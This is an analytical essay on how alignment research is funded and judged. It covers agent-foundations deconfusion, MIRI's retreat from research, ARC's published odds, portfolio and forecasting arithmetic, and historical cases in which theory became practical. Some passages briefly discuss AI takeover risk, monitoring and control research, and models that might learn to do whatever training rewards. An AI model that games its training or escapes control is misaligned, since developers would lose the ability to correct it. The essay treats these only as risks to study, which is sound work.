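Agent foundations research starts with basic theory. Gillen points out in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that most engineers can reason precisely about situations nobody has seen, but people who build AI can't. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* compares the missing theory to Newton's *Principia*. It also refers readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue about people who want to fly to the Moon before anyone has worked out the mathematics of orbits. Engineers built steam engines before thermodynamics, but they could try again after an explosion. Altair puts theory first because people may get only one chance to build a safe AI.

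Researchers in this field call their basic activity *deconfusion*, which means replacing a vague notion with one precise enough to reason about. For example, many arguments about dangerous AI assume that it will be a powerful optimiser, but people also call evolution and chess programs optimisers. Altair begins with the idea that an optimising process steers a system into a smaller region of its *state space*, the set of all conditions the system could be in. This suggests measuring optimisation by how much the process narrows the possibilities. If a system can start in any of 1,024 equally likely states and always ends in one of 4, the process has narrowed the possibilities by a factor of 256, or 8 bits, since 2⁸ = 256.

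Altair also keeps a list of examples for testing a definition. A ball that rolls into a valley passes, because it ends up at the bottom wherever on the slopes it starts. A bottle cap shows that the phrase "a smaller region" leaves open what the region is compared with. Without the cap, the water would spill into a far larger region of states, so the cap is a strong optimiser if the comparison is with what would otherwise have happened, which seems absurd. If the definition instead requires the system to start in a larger region and end in a smaller one, the cap fails, because the water was in the bottle all along.

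A definition of optimisation also has to specify how a system's states are described, because whether any optimisation has happened depends on the description. If some gas is released in one corner of a sealed, insulated box, it settles to the same temperature and pressure whichever corner it started in. Many starting states therefore end in one when described by temperature and pressure. But if the states are described by the position and velocity of every molecule, a standard theorem of mechanics shows that the region they occupy does not shrink.

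This work requires no experiments, and someone who has done it understands the word better than before. Researchers hope that a good definition would let people inspect a trained network and determine whether it contains an optimiser. It might also show whether a powerful optimiser could affect only a limited domain. Other researchers work on related ideas, including John Wentworth, who studies the concepts that different minds might share, and Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the Learning-Theoretic Agenda.

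### How anyone would know the concepts are right

Dovetail concedes in *Our research agenda* that these problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria". The group wants definitions that people will generally agree capture the relevant properties of AI systems. Such agreement is a weak test of a definition if those people share the same assumptions.

Altair doesn't think experiments would help at this stage. In *Agent foundations*, he compares being asked for an experiment to being asked why he hasn't "soldered up a prototype". Powerful agents don't exist yet, existing models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand, and he thinks researchers already have enough data about agents and only need to understand it. His precedent is computability theory, the mathematics of what any computer could calculate, which people worked out before they built modern computers.

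The anonymous critic finds this hard to believe. Humans and current AI models are both partly well described as agents, and the models are easy to experiment on. The critic sees no reason to trust a theory of agency about AGI if it explains nothing about either. The critic adds that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and that most of these frameworks were developed before deep learning became dominant. Nate Showell, another commenter, compares the field to string theory, which also studies things that experiments can't reach and makes no testable predictions about the systems available now.

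Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. One commenter doubted this, because their impression was that Turing's practical work grew out of his theory. Another, recalling a biography, replied that Turing designed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. If the theory did come first, Turing, like Newton, developed a theory that turned out to be useful although he had not designed it for practical use. That supports the historical argument, but agent foundations needs examples of people who set out to develop a theory to address a danger and succeeded in time.

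In reply to the main charge, Altair said he had meant experiments, not all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. He doesn't have one yet, so there are no predictions to check. Cole Wyeth offered one prediction that had apparently come true. He had expected language models, without extra training, to do reasonably well at predicting sequences from the universal distribution, an idealised mixture of every pattern a computer could generate. This is the sort of evidence the critics asked for, though Wyeth calls its link to theory very loose.

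The critic also says that Wentworth's one attempt to turn his theory into a practical product failed. Wentworth had written two years earlier that theory running ahead of practice could be a red flag. One failed product is weak evidence about the theory, but more such attempts would make the field much easier to judge.

Much of the dispute depends on what kind of thing agency is. Richard Ngo once argued that the study of intelligence might resemble sociology more than astronomy, in which case people could spend a long time on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. He now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. Mateusz Bagiński leaves the question open. If agency is like computation, theoretical work may be enough, but if it is like an ecosystem, researchers will have to observe and simulate it. Nobody can settle this from outside the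 field, which is a fair argument for letting a few people work on it.

Altair set himself rough dates. He began in 2022, and wrote in his agenda that he should have something fit to write up as a paper by the end of the third year and hoped for a substantial body of results, possibly negative ones, by the end of the sixth, which is 2027. In August 2025 he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if a theory ready for testing took a few more years. He could meet his six-year target with results that only other agent foundations researchers could assess, but that would not answer his critics.

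### Why MIRI moved away

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was long the main organisation doing this research, but it stopped in 2024. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, and agent foundations became its focus in 2013. From 2017 it put most of its effort into a more engineering-heavy programme and continued agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2020 it said the newer programme had "largely failed".

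In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and had become more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the race to smarter-than-human AI. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave. The announcement praised the team's "stellar work", but as AI advanced, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella. A member of the team wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that dealing with the decision had taken much of his research time that year.

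The stated reason was time. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI. But the January announcement also says that humanity's understanding of how to align such systems fell vastly short of what was needed, and that little progress had been made relative to that need, "including at MIRI". A footnote adds that Soares and Yudkowsky both believed people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make humans smarter.

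Time pressure probably still determined when MIRI made the move, but whether research is "too late" depends on its speed as well as the deadline. MIRI's decision is substantial evidence that agent foundations, at the pace of the 2010s and early 2020s, would not succeed before AGI. It is much weaker evidence that the questions have no answers or that the concepts are wrong, and MIRI made neither claim.

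The effort was also tiny. MIRI didn't try to expand the team in 2021 or 2022, and a commenter on the January announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions. The commenter thought technical alignment might be solved within ten years, because conceptual progress can come suddenly. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks progress has to be slow, but it depends on the same hindsight as the argument from Newton and Darwin.

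Several of the researchers have since regrouped at Resolution, a large new nonprofit that combines theoretical and empirical research on alignment. Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat work there with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni, and they intend to continue the tradition that produced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Money is less of a constraint than it was, although the grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* covers the whole organisation, and $52 million of it is conditional on hiring and computing needs.

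Even so, Gillen largely agrees with MIRI about time. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. The team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI could speed up its research, and Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help.

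## The view that agendas are bets to be priced and funded as a portfolio

MIRI and Gillen both doubt that agent foundations will be useful in time if superintelligence comes soon. Someone who agrees with them can still want to fund the work, because a project that will probably fail can be worth funding if its success would matter enough. An investor may back a start-up with a one-in-ten chance of success for the same reason. On this view, a researcher needs to state the odds, estimate what success would be worth, and name the results that would show the bet was lost, but doesn't need to beat a baseline on a proxy task or appeal to Newton's example.

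Paul Christiano did most of this in 2026, when he returned to ARC as executive director and published his estimates along with the news.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano puts a 20–30% chance on existing methods breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman. He means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He sorts most current research into three groups: how models generalise from their training, how to monitor and control them, and how to detect misalignment. He expects the methods within a group to fail together. For example, capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the training. Every attempt to steer generalisation would then fail, and better detection would reveal the problem without giving developers a new way to fix it. He sees ARC as the most promising single backup plan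 for that situation.

ARC is making two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts about a 10% chance on ARC achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. To meet those goals, he says, ARC's methods would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently, work on models trained on real-world data, and answer questions about behaviour that sampling cannot. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years, including some smaller paths to impact, would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

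That fall is 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the risk. Leaving aside the smaller paths, Christiano's figures imply that

0.10 × (cut in risk if ARC succeeds) × (ARC's share of the credit) = 0.02

so the two unknown factors multiply to 0.2. ARC's share of the credit is the part of the benefit that would not have happened without it. Success might halve the risk, with ARC deserving 40% of the credit, or it might remove four-fifths of the risk, with ARC deserving a quarter. Christiano gives neither figure. He says only that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that ARC's work now makes success significantly more likely. Because the cut includes adoption, a method that developers would use only half the time has to remove twice as much risk when they do use it.

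The reduction in risk is proportional to the chance of success. If that chance were 1% instead of 10%, and everything else stayed the same, ARC's work would reduce the risk from 20% to 19.96%. Informed people disagree about the chance of success by more than a factor of ten. According to David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), ARC's staff usually give the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, while Matolcsi, who left ARC because of his doubts, gives them roughly zero.

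The value of a backup plan also depends on how the main plan fails. Christiano thinks existing methods may well be good enough in principle, but that developers may implement them too badly to prevent a takeover. He counts this among the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Suppose bad implementation accounts for half the takeover risk, and ARC can do nothing about that half. Complete success would then cut the risk by at most half, and ARC would need at least 40% of the credit for that reduction to justify the factor of 0.2. This is possible, but it is a lot for one small organisation.

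### The value of failing early

Christiano adds that if ARC's bet is failing, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is also prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as the training process itself.

Stopping failing projects early could let a funder support many more projects. Suppose each project costs the same amount per year, runs for five years and has a 10% chance of success. If the funder can recognise half of the failing projects after one year and stop funding them, the average project lasts 3.2 years instead of five, so the same budget pays for about 56% more projects. This increases the expected number of successes as much as raising each project's chance of success from 10% to nearly 16% would, and it may be easier to arrange.

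A stopping condition saves nothing unless somebody actually stops. It needs a date and a result that an outsider could check, and "significant" is too vague to check without a number.

### Ten bets at one in ten

If funders back many gambles as promising as ARC, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how correlated they are. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each have about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the ten succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but if one working method is enough, further successes add little, so a funder should greatly prefer the independent projects.

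Real agendas are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some shared assumption is false and all ten projects fail, and that otherwise each has an independent 20% chance of success. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is about 45%. Foundational agendas do share such assumptions, including that there will be enough time and that developers will use what the theorists find. To guard against short timelines, a funder needs bets that could produce results sooner, like those of Nanda's team, or efforts to delay superintelligence. Adding more kinds of mathematics won't help with that risk.

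A project's value also depends on how correlated it is with the others a funder supports. A funder who already supports a project with a 10% chance of success gains nothing from an exact copy, but adding an independent project with only a 5% chance would raise the chance of at least one success to 14.5%. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* uses this kind of reasoning to explain a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, a fund created by AISI. The company devotes much of its alignment effort to methods that should scale with its models. It wants outsiders to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods don't scale as expected.

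### Many bets in one organisation

Researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, founded Resolution (originally called Sequent) around the idea of a portfolio. They don't know of any approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself. They plan to pursue many at once, all of which could fail, and hope that any success would give people better reasons for confidence before they train a superintelligence. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years.

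A funder could diversify about as well by supporting a dozen separate groups, but Resolution argues for a single organisation because a partial success in one area can fill a gap left by a partial success in another. One of its examples is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers might use game theory to show that the debaters' best strategies are safe, but this is useless if practical training never reaches those strategies. They might be able to use learning theory to find out whether it does.

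The simple portfolio calculation leaves this out because it treats every project as a complete success or a complete failure. Suppose two independent agendas each have a 10% chance of full success and a 30% chance of partial success. The chance that at least one fully succeeds is 19%. If two partial successes can be combined into a full one, the chance of a full success rises to 28%. Resolution adds that groups in separate organisations might share ideas only every six months, which allows very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away.

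The drawback is that people in the same building also come to share assumptions, and then their bets fail together. Resolution thinks safety research inside AI companies has collapsed into too few bets, and it worries that its own work could narrow in the same way. To prevent this, it gives a handful of research directors substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring, although they all report to Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist. It also admits that it may recruit experienced researchers whom other new organisations need. The argument about filling gaps is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly the founders' experience of working together, so it is too early to know whether the gain outweighs the loss of independence.

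### Why a funder would bet $160 million in six weeks

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, is Resolution's only funder for now. Its grant is $160 million, of which $108 million is unconditional. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains the reasoning behind the grant, which is the funder's largest ever for AI safety and an example of its policy to "bet big from the start" when it has high conviction. The funder thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. The funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in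 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The grant that supports all of Resolution's bets is therefore less than a sixth of what the funder expects to commit in 2026.

In 2016 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made a general case for funding long shots, saying it was open to supporting work more than 90% likely to fail. For example, it would consider two $1 million grants equally promising if one were certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It did not expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. It accepted that outsiders would often think it overconfident and underinformed, and that there was some real risk they would be right.

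The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* is a little more cautious. The funder now suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to sometimes favour the lower-risk option, even when the riskier one looks better on paper. It still doesn't require strong evidence, but it doesn't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. Christiano's definition of success would pass this test, but much of agent foundations might not, since Dovetail concedes that its problems lack well-defined success criteria.

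### Sixty smaller bets

AISI's Alignment Project spread its money much more widely. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their theories of change, plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding. OpenAI says individual projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million from a fund of more than £27 million.

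A project was relevant if it addressed one of two questions in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, or how to design systems that don't try. These questions leave room for a lot of theory. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Its designers intend its behaviour to follow a known probability distribution, so that people can better predict which solution training will reach. The researchers will test it at meaningful scale and check whether the predictability gives any practical control over what a model learns. Either test could fail within the life of a grant, so funders can check this foundational bet early.

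About seven in eight applicants dropped out at the first stage, before AISI's staff had helped anyone with a theory of change. About six in ten of the rest were successful. Most of the selection therefore depended on the first reading, where a good idea with a badly explained path to use could easily have lost to a weaker idea whose path was explained better.

AISI's procedure also prices bets only loosely. Of its five criteria, feasibility is the closest to a probability, and none measures how much risk a success would remove. The criteria also apply to one proposal at a time, so they can't distinguish a new bet from a near copy of one already chosen. The range of subjects, from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, probably makes the bets somewhat independent anyway. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to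 offer other academic grants. AISI's alignment team ran the project, and several of its members then helped found Resolution, so the two portfolios partly reflect the same people's judgement.

### Are the numbers invented?

The usual defense of a figure like 10%, which may be little more than intuition, is that people who refuse to give a number still act on their intuition, and that a number gives others something specific to dispute. Christiano's estimates do help locate disagreements. If "very likely" means 90% for his first bet, and "less than 50-50" means 40% for the second, there is a 36% chance that both are right. For the overall chance to be 10%, everything else, including finishing in time, needs to have about a 28% chance. A critic who accepts both bets but gives the remaining work only a 3% chance can see that the disagreement is about the remaining work.

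An agenda's estimated chance of success is hard to check. If the estimate is 10%, failure is the expected result, and even ten failures in a row are weak evidence against it. Ten independent projects would all fail about 35% of the time if each had a 10% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each had a 1% chance, so ten failures favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 2.6. The field doesn't have ten comparable agendas that have run to completion, and it may not have time to wait for them.

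Forecasts about grants provide a larger sample. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) examined 743 scored forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff. Events that staff had given a chance of 10% or less, averaging 6%, happened 12% of the time, so staff had not been too optimistic about them. The eight events given a chance above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time. The staff's mean Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), was 0.217, better than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

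These are modest results, but the staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. The bigger problem is that they were typically forecasting whether a grantee would hire enough people or whether the funder would want to renew the grant, and about half of the forecasts looked no more than two years ahead. Staff also usually scored their own forecasts. Longer-range forecasts are harder to learn from. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that past ones were often too vague to judge.

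Stating the odds that an agenda will succeed helps people compare assumptions and find disagreements. But no one yet has a track record showing they can tell an agenda with a 10% chance of success from one with a 1% chance, and a tenfold error is large enough to reverse many funding decisions.

### When the stakes swamp the odds

Suppose an AI takeover has a 20% probability and would kill all eight billion people. If ARC's chance of success were one in 100,000 instead of one in ten, and the other factors still multiplied to 0.2, its work would still save 3,200 lives in expectation. With stakes this large, almost any odds above zero seem to justify the work. Philosophers call the extreme version of this reasoning *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet. A victim who simply multiplies the reward by its probability has to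 hand the wallet over.

Matolcsi takes this point seriously. He writes that if he gave ARC more than a roughly zero chance of success only because he feared being overconfident, he would be obliged to work there, given the stakes, so he relies on his own view of the agenda. His reasoning is candid, but it lets the consequences of an estimate influence the estimate.

A better reply is to compare ARC with other ways of reducing the same risk. The same eight billion lives are at stake in each case, so the stakes cancel out. At odds of one in 100,000, ARC would remove 0.0002% of the takeover risk, and a routine improvement in monitoring that removed 0.001% would be five times as valuable. Large stakes are a reason to work on the problem, but not a reason to choose any particular agenda. Christiano's argument is much stronger in this comparison if the odds are 10% than if they are 1%, so the uncertainty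 about the odds matters more.

Choosing among many agendas also makes a funder more likely to overestimate the one it picks. If a funder makes a rough guess about each of fifty long shots and supports the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high, because an overestimated agenda is more likely to rank first. This is a good reason to discount the highest estimates, and to discount them more when there is less evidence behind them.

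### Paying for confidence

The people who know an agenda best usually want it to continue. Christiano published ARC's odds in a post that invited readers to apply for jobs there. There is no reason to doubt that he believes them, but a grant applicant who claims a 10% chance of success looks ten times better than an equally good one who admits to 1%. If funders take such figures at face value, they will end up funding the most confident researchers.

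Funders also encourage ambition. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged more ambitious plans, and their conversations led to a $1 million grant and eventually to Theorem, a software verification start-up. This may well have been a good decision, but applicants will learn from such stories that bigger plans do better. A colleague comments that without Mendel, the funder would have made fewer and less effective grants for theory and interpretability, because the colleague knows those areas much less well. With so few people able to judge theory, funders are less likely to notice an overconfident claim and discount it.

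The way funders count their successes can make this worse. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites a $143,000 grant from 2023 that helped start Timaeus, which grew, merged into Resolution and so shared in the $160 million. Manifund, which lets individual experts give away part of its budget, presents this as evidence that its programme works. The grant shows that its experts spotted a team early that a much larger funder later wanted to support, but not that singular learning theory has made any AI system safer. If funders treat each other's grants as successes, an agenda can build up a long record of success without anyone testing its central claim.

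Funders have some defences. Coefficient Giving looks for people with strong track records, and its investigators record their own forecasts of a grant's success and follow them over time. It also knows that how polished a project looks early on can be misleading. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* recalls that MATS, now a major training programme for AI safety researchers, began as a side project by some students affiliated with a Stanford initiative and had five fellows in its first cohort. Resolution counts evidence that alignment is difficult as a result worth publishing, which gives its researchers less reason to hide failures. It also stays outside the AI companies, partly so that it can speak loudly about any obstacles it finds.

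Paying in stages would be a stronger defence, because it ties money to the stopping conditions that this view requires. Part of Resolution's grant is conditional, but it depends on hiring and computing needs, which can both grow while every research bet is failing. A funder could agree with researchers beforehand on a result that would release the next payment. For ARC, Christiano's 6 to 12 months would be a natural deadline.

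## How deep theory became practical in past cases

A funder who sets a deadline for a theory needs some idea of how long theories take to become useful. The best-known examples took between 35 and 210 years, but for much of that time nobody was trying to use the theory. The delay depended heavily on what else had to exist before the theory could be used.

### Number theory and public-key cryptography

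In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders that generalized one Pierre de Fermat had stated in 1640. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory. In 1973 a mathematician in British intelligence used it to design a method of encryption.

People who wanted to exchange secret messages had always needed to share a secret key beforehand. Ellis, who worked on communications security for British intelligence, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing these keys was difficult for the armed forces in the 1960s. Like everyone else, he thought it obvious that secret messages required a shared key. Then he learned of a wartime report from Bell Telephone on secure phone calls. The recipient would add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtract it, which nobody else could do. The callers needed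 no shared secret because the recipient took part in the encryption.

Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way. In 1970 he proved that it could in principle, using look-up tables far too large to build. His number theory was weak, so he left the practical version to others, and Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. This work was secret. Diffie and Hellman arrived at the idea independently in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman gave it a practical form in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. Their method, RSA, is essentially the one Cocks had found.

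In a tiny example, the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33. She works out (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and keeps it secret. She then picks two numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, such as 3 and 7. She publishes the 3 and keeps the 7 secret.

To send her the number 4, someone calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. She raises 31 to the power 7 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. She can do this in steps. 31² leaves a remainder of 4, so 31⁶ leaves the same remainder as 4³, which is 31. 31⁷ then leaves the same remainder as 31 × 31, which is 4, the original message.

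Euler's theorem explains why this works. Any number that shares no factor with 33 leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to the power 20 and divided by 33. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message to the power 3 × 7 = 21, one more than 20, so the remainder is the message itself. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 20 and then the decryption exponent, 7. Rivest and colleagues recommended primes of 100 digits each because nobody knew a feasible way to factor the product of two such numbers. Finding a suitable prime meant testing about 115 candidates, at several seconds each on a fast computer of the time.

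Euler's contemporaries could have followed every step, but they had no computers to find the primes and no networks on which strangers needed to exchange secrets. Diffie and Hellman attributed the need to the spread of communication between computers. The theory of how much computation a problem requires, which gives "too hard to crack" a precise meaning, was also new, and lecture slides from MIT date its beginning to 1965. Above all, nobody had asked the question. Once Ellis stated it and proved an answer existed, someone who knew number theory found a practical answer in less than four years.

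### Boole's algebra and relay circuits

George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, hoping to describe the laws of thought. Ninety years later Claude Shannon, an MIT student who had come across the algebra in an undergraduate course, was working with the relays that controlled an early mechanical computer. Relays are switches that an electric current opens or closes. Shannon saw that Boole's rules applied to circuits, because two switches in a row carry current only if the first *and* the second are closed, while two side by side carry it if the first *or* the second is closed.

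Suppose current should flow when switches A and B are closed, or when A and C are. A circuit that follows this description literally needs four switches. Boole's rules show that "(A and B) or (A and C)" is equivalent to "A and (B or C)", which needs only three. Telephone exchanges contained thousands of relays, and engineers had been finding such savings by experience.

The physicist Paul Ehrenfest had suggested applying Boole's algebra to circuits in 1910, with little effect. In the 1930s, Akira Nakashima in Japan and Viktor Shestakov in the Soviet Union independently reached results similar to Shannon's. Three people probably made the same connection within a few years, after decades in which hardly anyone had, because circuits had become large enough to need an algebra.

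### Shannon's limit and Gallager's codes

In 1948 Shannon, by then at Bell Labs, proved that every noisy channel has a *capacity*. Below this rate of transmission, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, and above it no code can. If a channel flips each binary digit with probability *p*, its capacity in digits of message per digit sent is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A channel that flips 11% of binary digits has a capacity of about 0.5 message digits per transmitted digit, so a good code needs only slightly more than two transmitted digits for each message digit. The obvious method of sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote needs three, and still leaves about 3.4% of the message digits wrong.

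Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not provide a usable one. His proof relied on codes chosen at random, and the obvious way to decode one is to compare what arrived with every possible message. For a 500-bit message, that means 2⁵⁰⁰ comparisons. Engineers therefore took a long time to find practical codes with the performance he had proved possible.

Robert Gallager came close in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT. His codes use many simple checks, each requiring a small group of digits to add up to an even number. The decoder passes estimates back and forth between the digits and the checks until they agree, which takes far less work than comparing every message. But the computers of the time could barely simulate long codes like these, and most engineers turned to other methods.

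In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which needed less than 20% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. Other researchers then rediscovered Gallager's codes, which performed about as well or better and are now used in wi-fi and 5G phones.

Berrou's group worked largely by engineering intuition and didn't derive turbo codes from Shannon's theorem. The theorem mainly provided a target. For 45 years anyone with a new code could measure how far it fell short, and in 1993 specialists could see at once that the result was extraordinary, though some assumed it was a mistake. The theory also had practical uses before turbo codes, since space probes carried less powerful codes from the 1960s.

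### Radon's theorem and the CT scanner

In 1917 the mathematician Johann Radon proved that if one knows the total of a quantity along every straight line through a flat region, one can work out its value at every point. A CT scanner solves this problem for the density of the body. It measures how much of each X-ray beam the body absorbs, which gives the total density along the beam's path, and a computer combines thousands of these totals into a picture.

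The scanner has to look from several directions because different slices of the body can give the same measurements from two. Suppose a slice is divided into four squares, with densities 1 and 4 in the top row and 3 and 2 in the bottom row. Both rows add up to 5, and the columns add up to 4 and 6. A second slice with densities 2 and 3 in both rows has the same four totals, so measurements along the rows and columns can't distinguish them. A diagonal beam through the top left and bottom right squares can, because the total is 3 for the first slice and 5 for the second.

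Radon's 1917 theorem had very little to do with the invention of the CT scanner, though people often tell the story as one of a pure theorem that found its use after 54 years. Godfrey Hounsfield's team scanned its first patient in 1971, after computers and sensitive detectors had become available. His machine didn't use the theorem, but solved a large set of equations step by step. Allan Cormack, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hounsfield, had worked out the mathematics independently in the 1950s and 1960s. He had searched the literature and asked mathematicians, but learned of Radon's paper only after publishing his own. Later scanners used formulas closely related to Radon's.

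### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Supporters of learning theory prefer to cite the steam engine, because the machine came before the theory, as it has with neural networks. Hoogland presents this as a story about safety. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich and killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. In Hoogland's account, thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases then brought a deeper understanding, and catastrophe theory helped engineers to see when mechanical systems will suddenly break. Simon and colleagues claim only that steam engines helped to motivate thermodynamics, which is much easier to defend. They list this among the scientific reasons for wanting a theory, separately from the safety reasons.

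Thermodynamics grew out of a question about efficiency. Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that the work an engine can get from heat is limited by the temperatures it runs between, and by the early 1850s Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had built the modern theory. The largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the cold side is at 20°C, the limit is 21% for steam at 100°C and 35% for steam at 180°C. But water boils at 180°C only under about ten times atmospheric pressure, so an engineer who took the theory to heart had a reason to build *more* dangerous boilers.

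Whether a boiler bursts depends mainly on its pressure, its diameter, and the thickness and condition of its metal. The French government issued a rule about this in 1828, more than twenty years before Clausius. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, knows of no earlier equation that fixed the legal shape of a technical object:

*t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness in millimetres, *d* the diameter in centimetres and *n* the highest working pressure in atmospheres. Under this rule, which does not depend on the theory of heat, a boiler one metre wide working at five atmospheres needed walls 10.2 millimetres thick.

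### What made boilers safer

Boiler deaths in Britain kept rising after the theory arrived. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 209 deaths from boilers on land in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, although better records and the wider use of steam account for part of the increase. Deaths began to fall around 1870, while the number of boilers kept growing. From 1882 to 1885, deaths averaged about 31 a year.

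Bartrip finds the fall difficult to explain. He suggests it may have come from better riveting, private inspection, medical care, more careful managers and workers, an 1880 law on employers' liability, and the mild steel that replaced wrought iron from 1865. He doesn't mention thermodynamics. Most of these improvements plainly didn't need physics, though a historian of regulation could have overlooked some contribution from it.

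Fressoz gives more of the credit to inspection. In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both Britain and France, but only about 2 in 10,000 of the British boilers that insurance companies inspected. One insurer charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 to insure it. Bartrip is more sceptical, because fewer than a fifth of British boilers had independent inspection in 1870, and the firms that paid for it may have been more careful anyway. Their care could account for much of the difference between insured and uninsured boilers, but it explains less well why the national rate fell as insurance spread to about half of all boilers.

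Theory explains even less of the difference in boiler explosion rates between countries. For 1882–92, Fressoz reports 20 explosions per 10,000 boilers in the United States, about 5 in Britain and France, and 2.2 in Germany. Engineers in all four countries could read the same thermodynamics, but many American boilers were low-quality, unsupervised machines in remote sawmills. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reports that 47 of the previous year's 170 American explosions occurred in sawmills and other woodworking mills.

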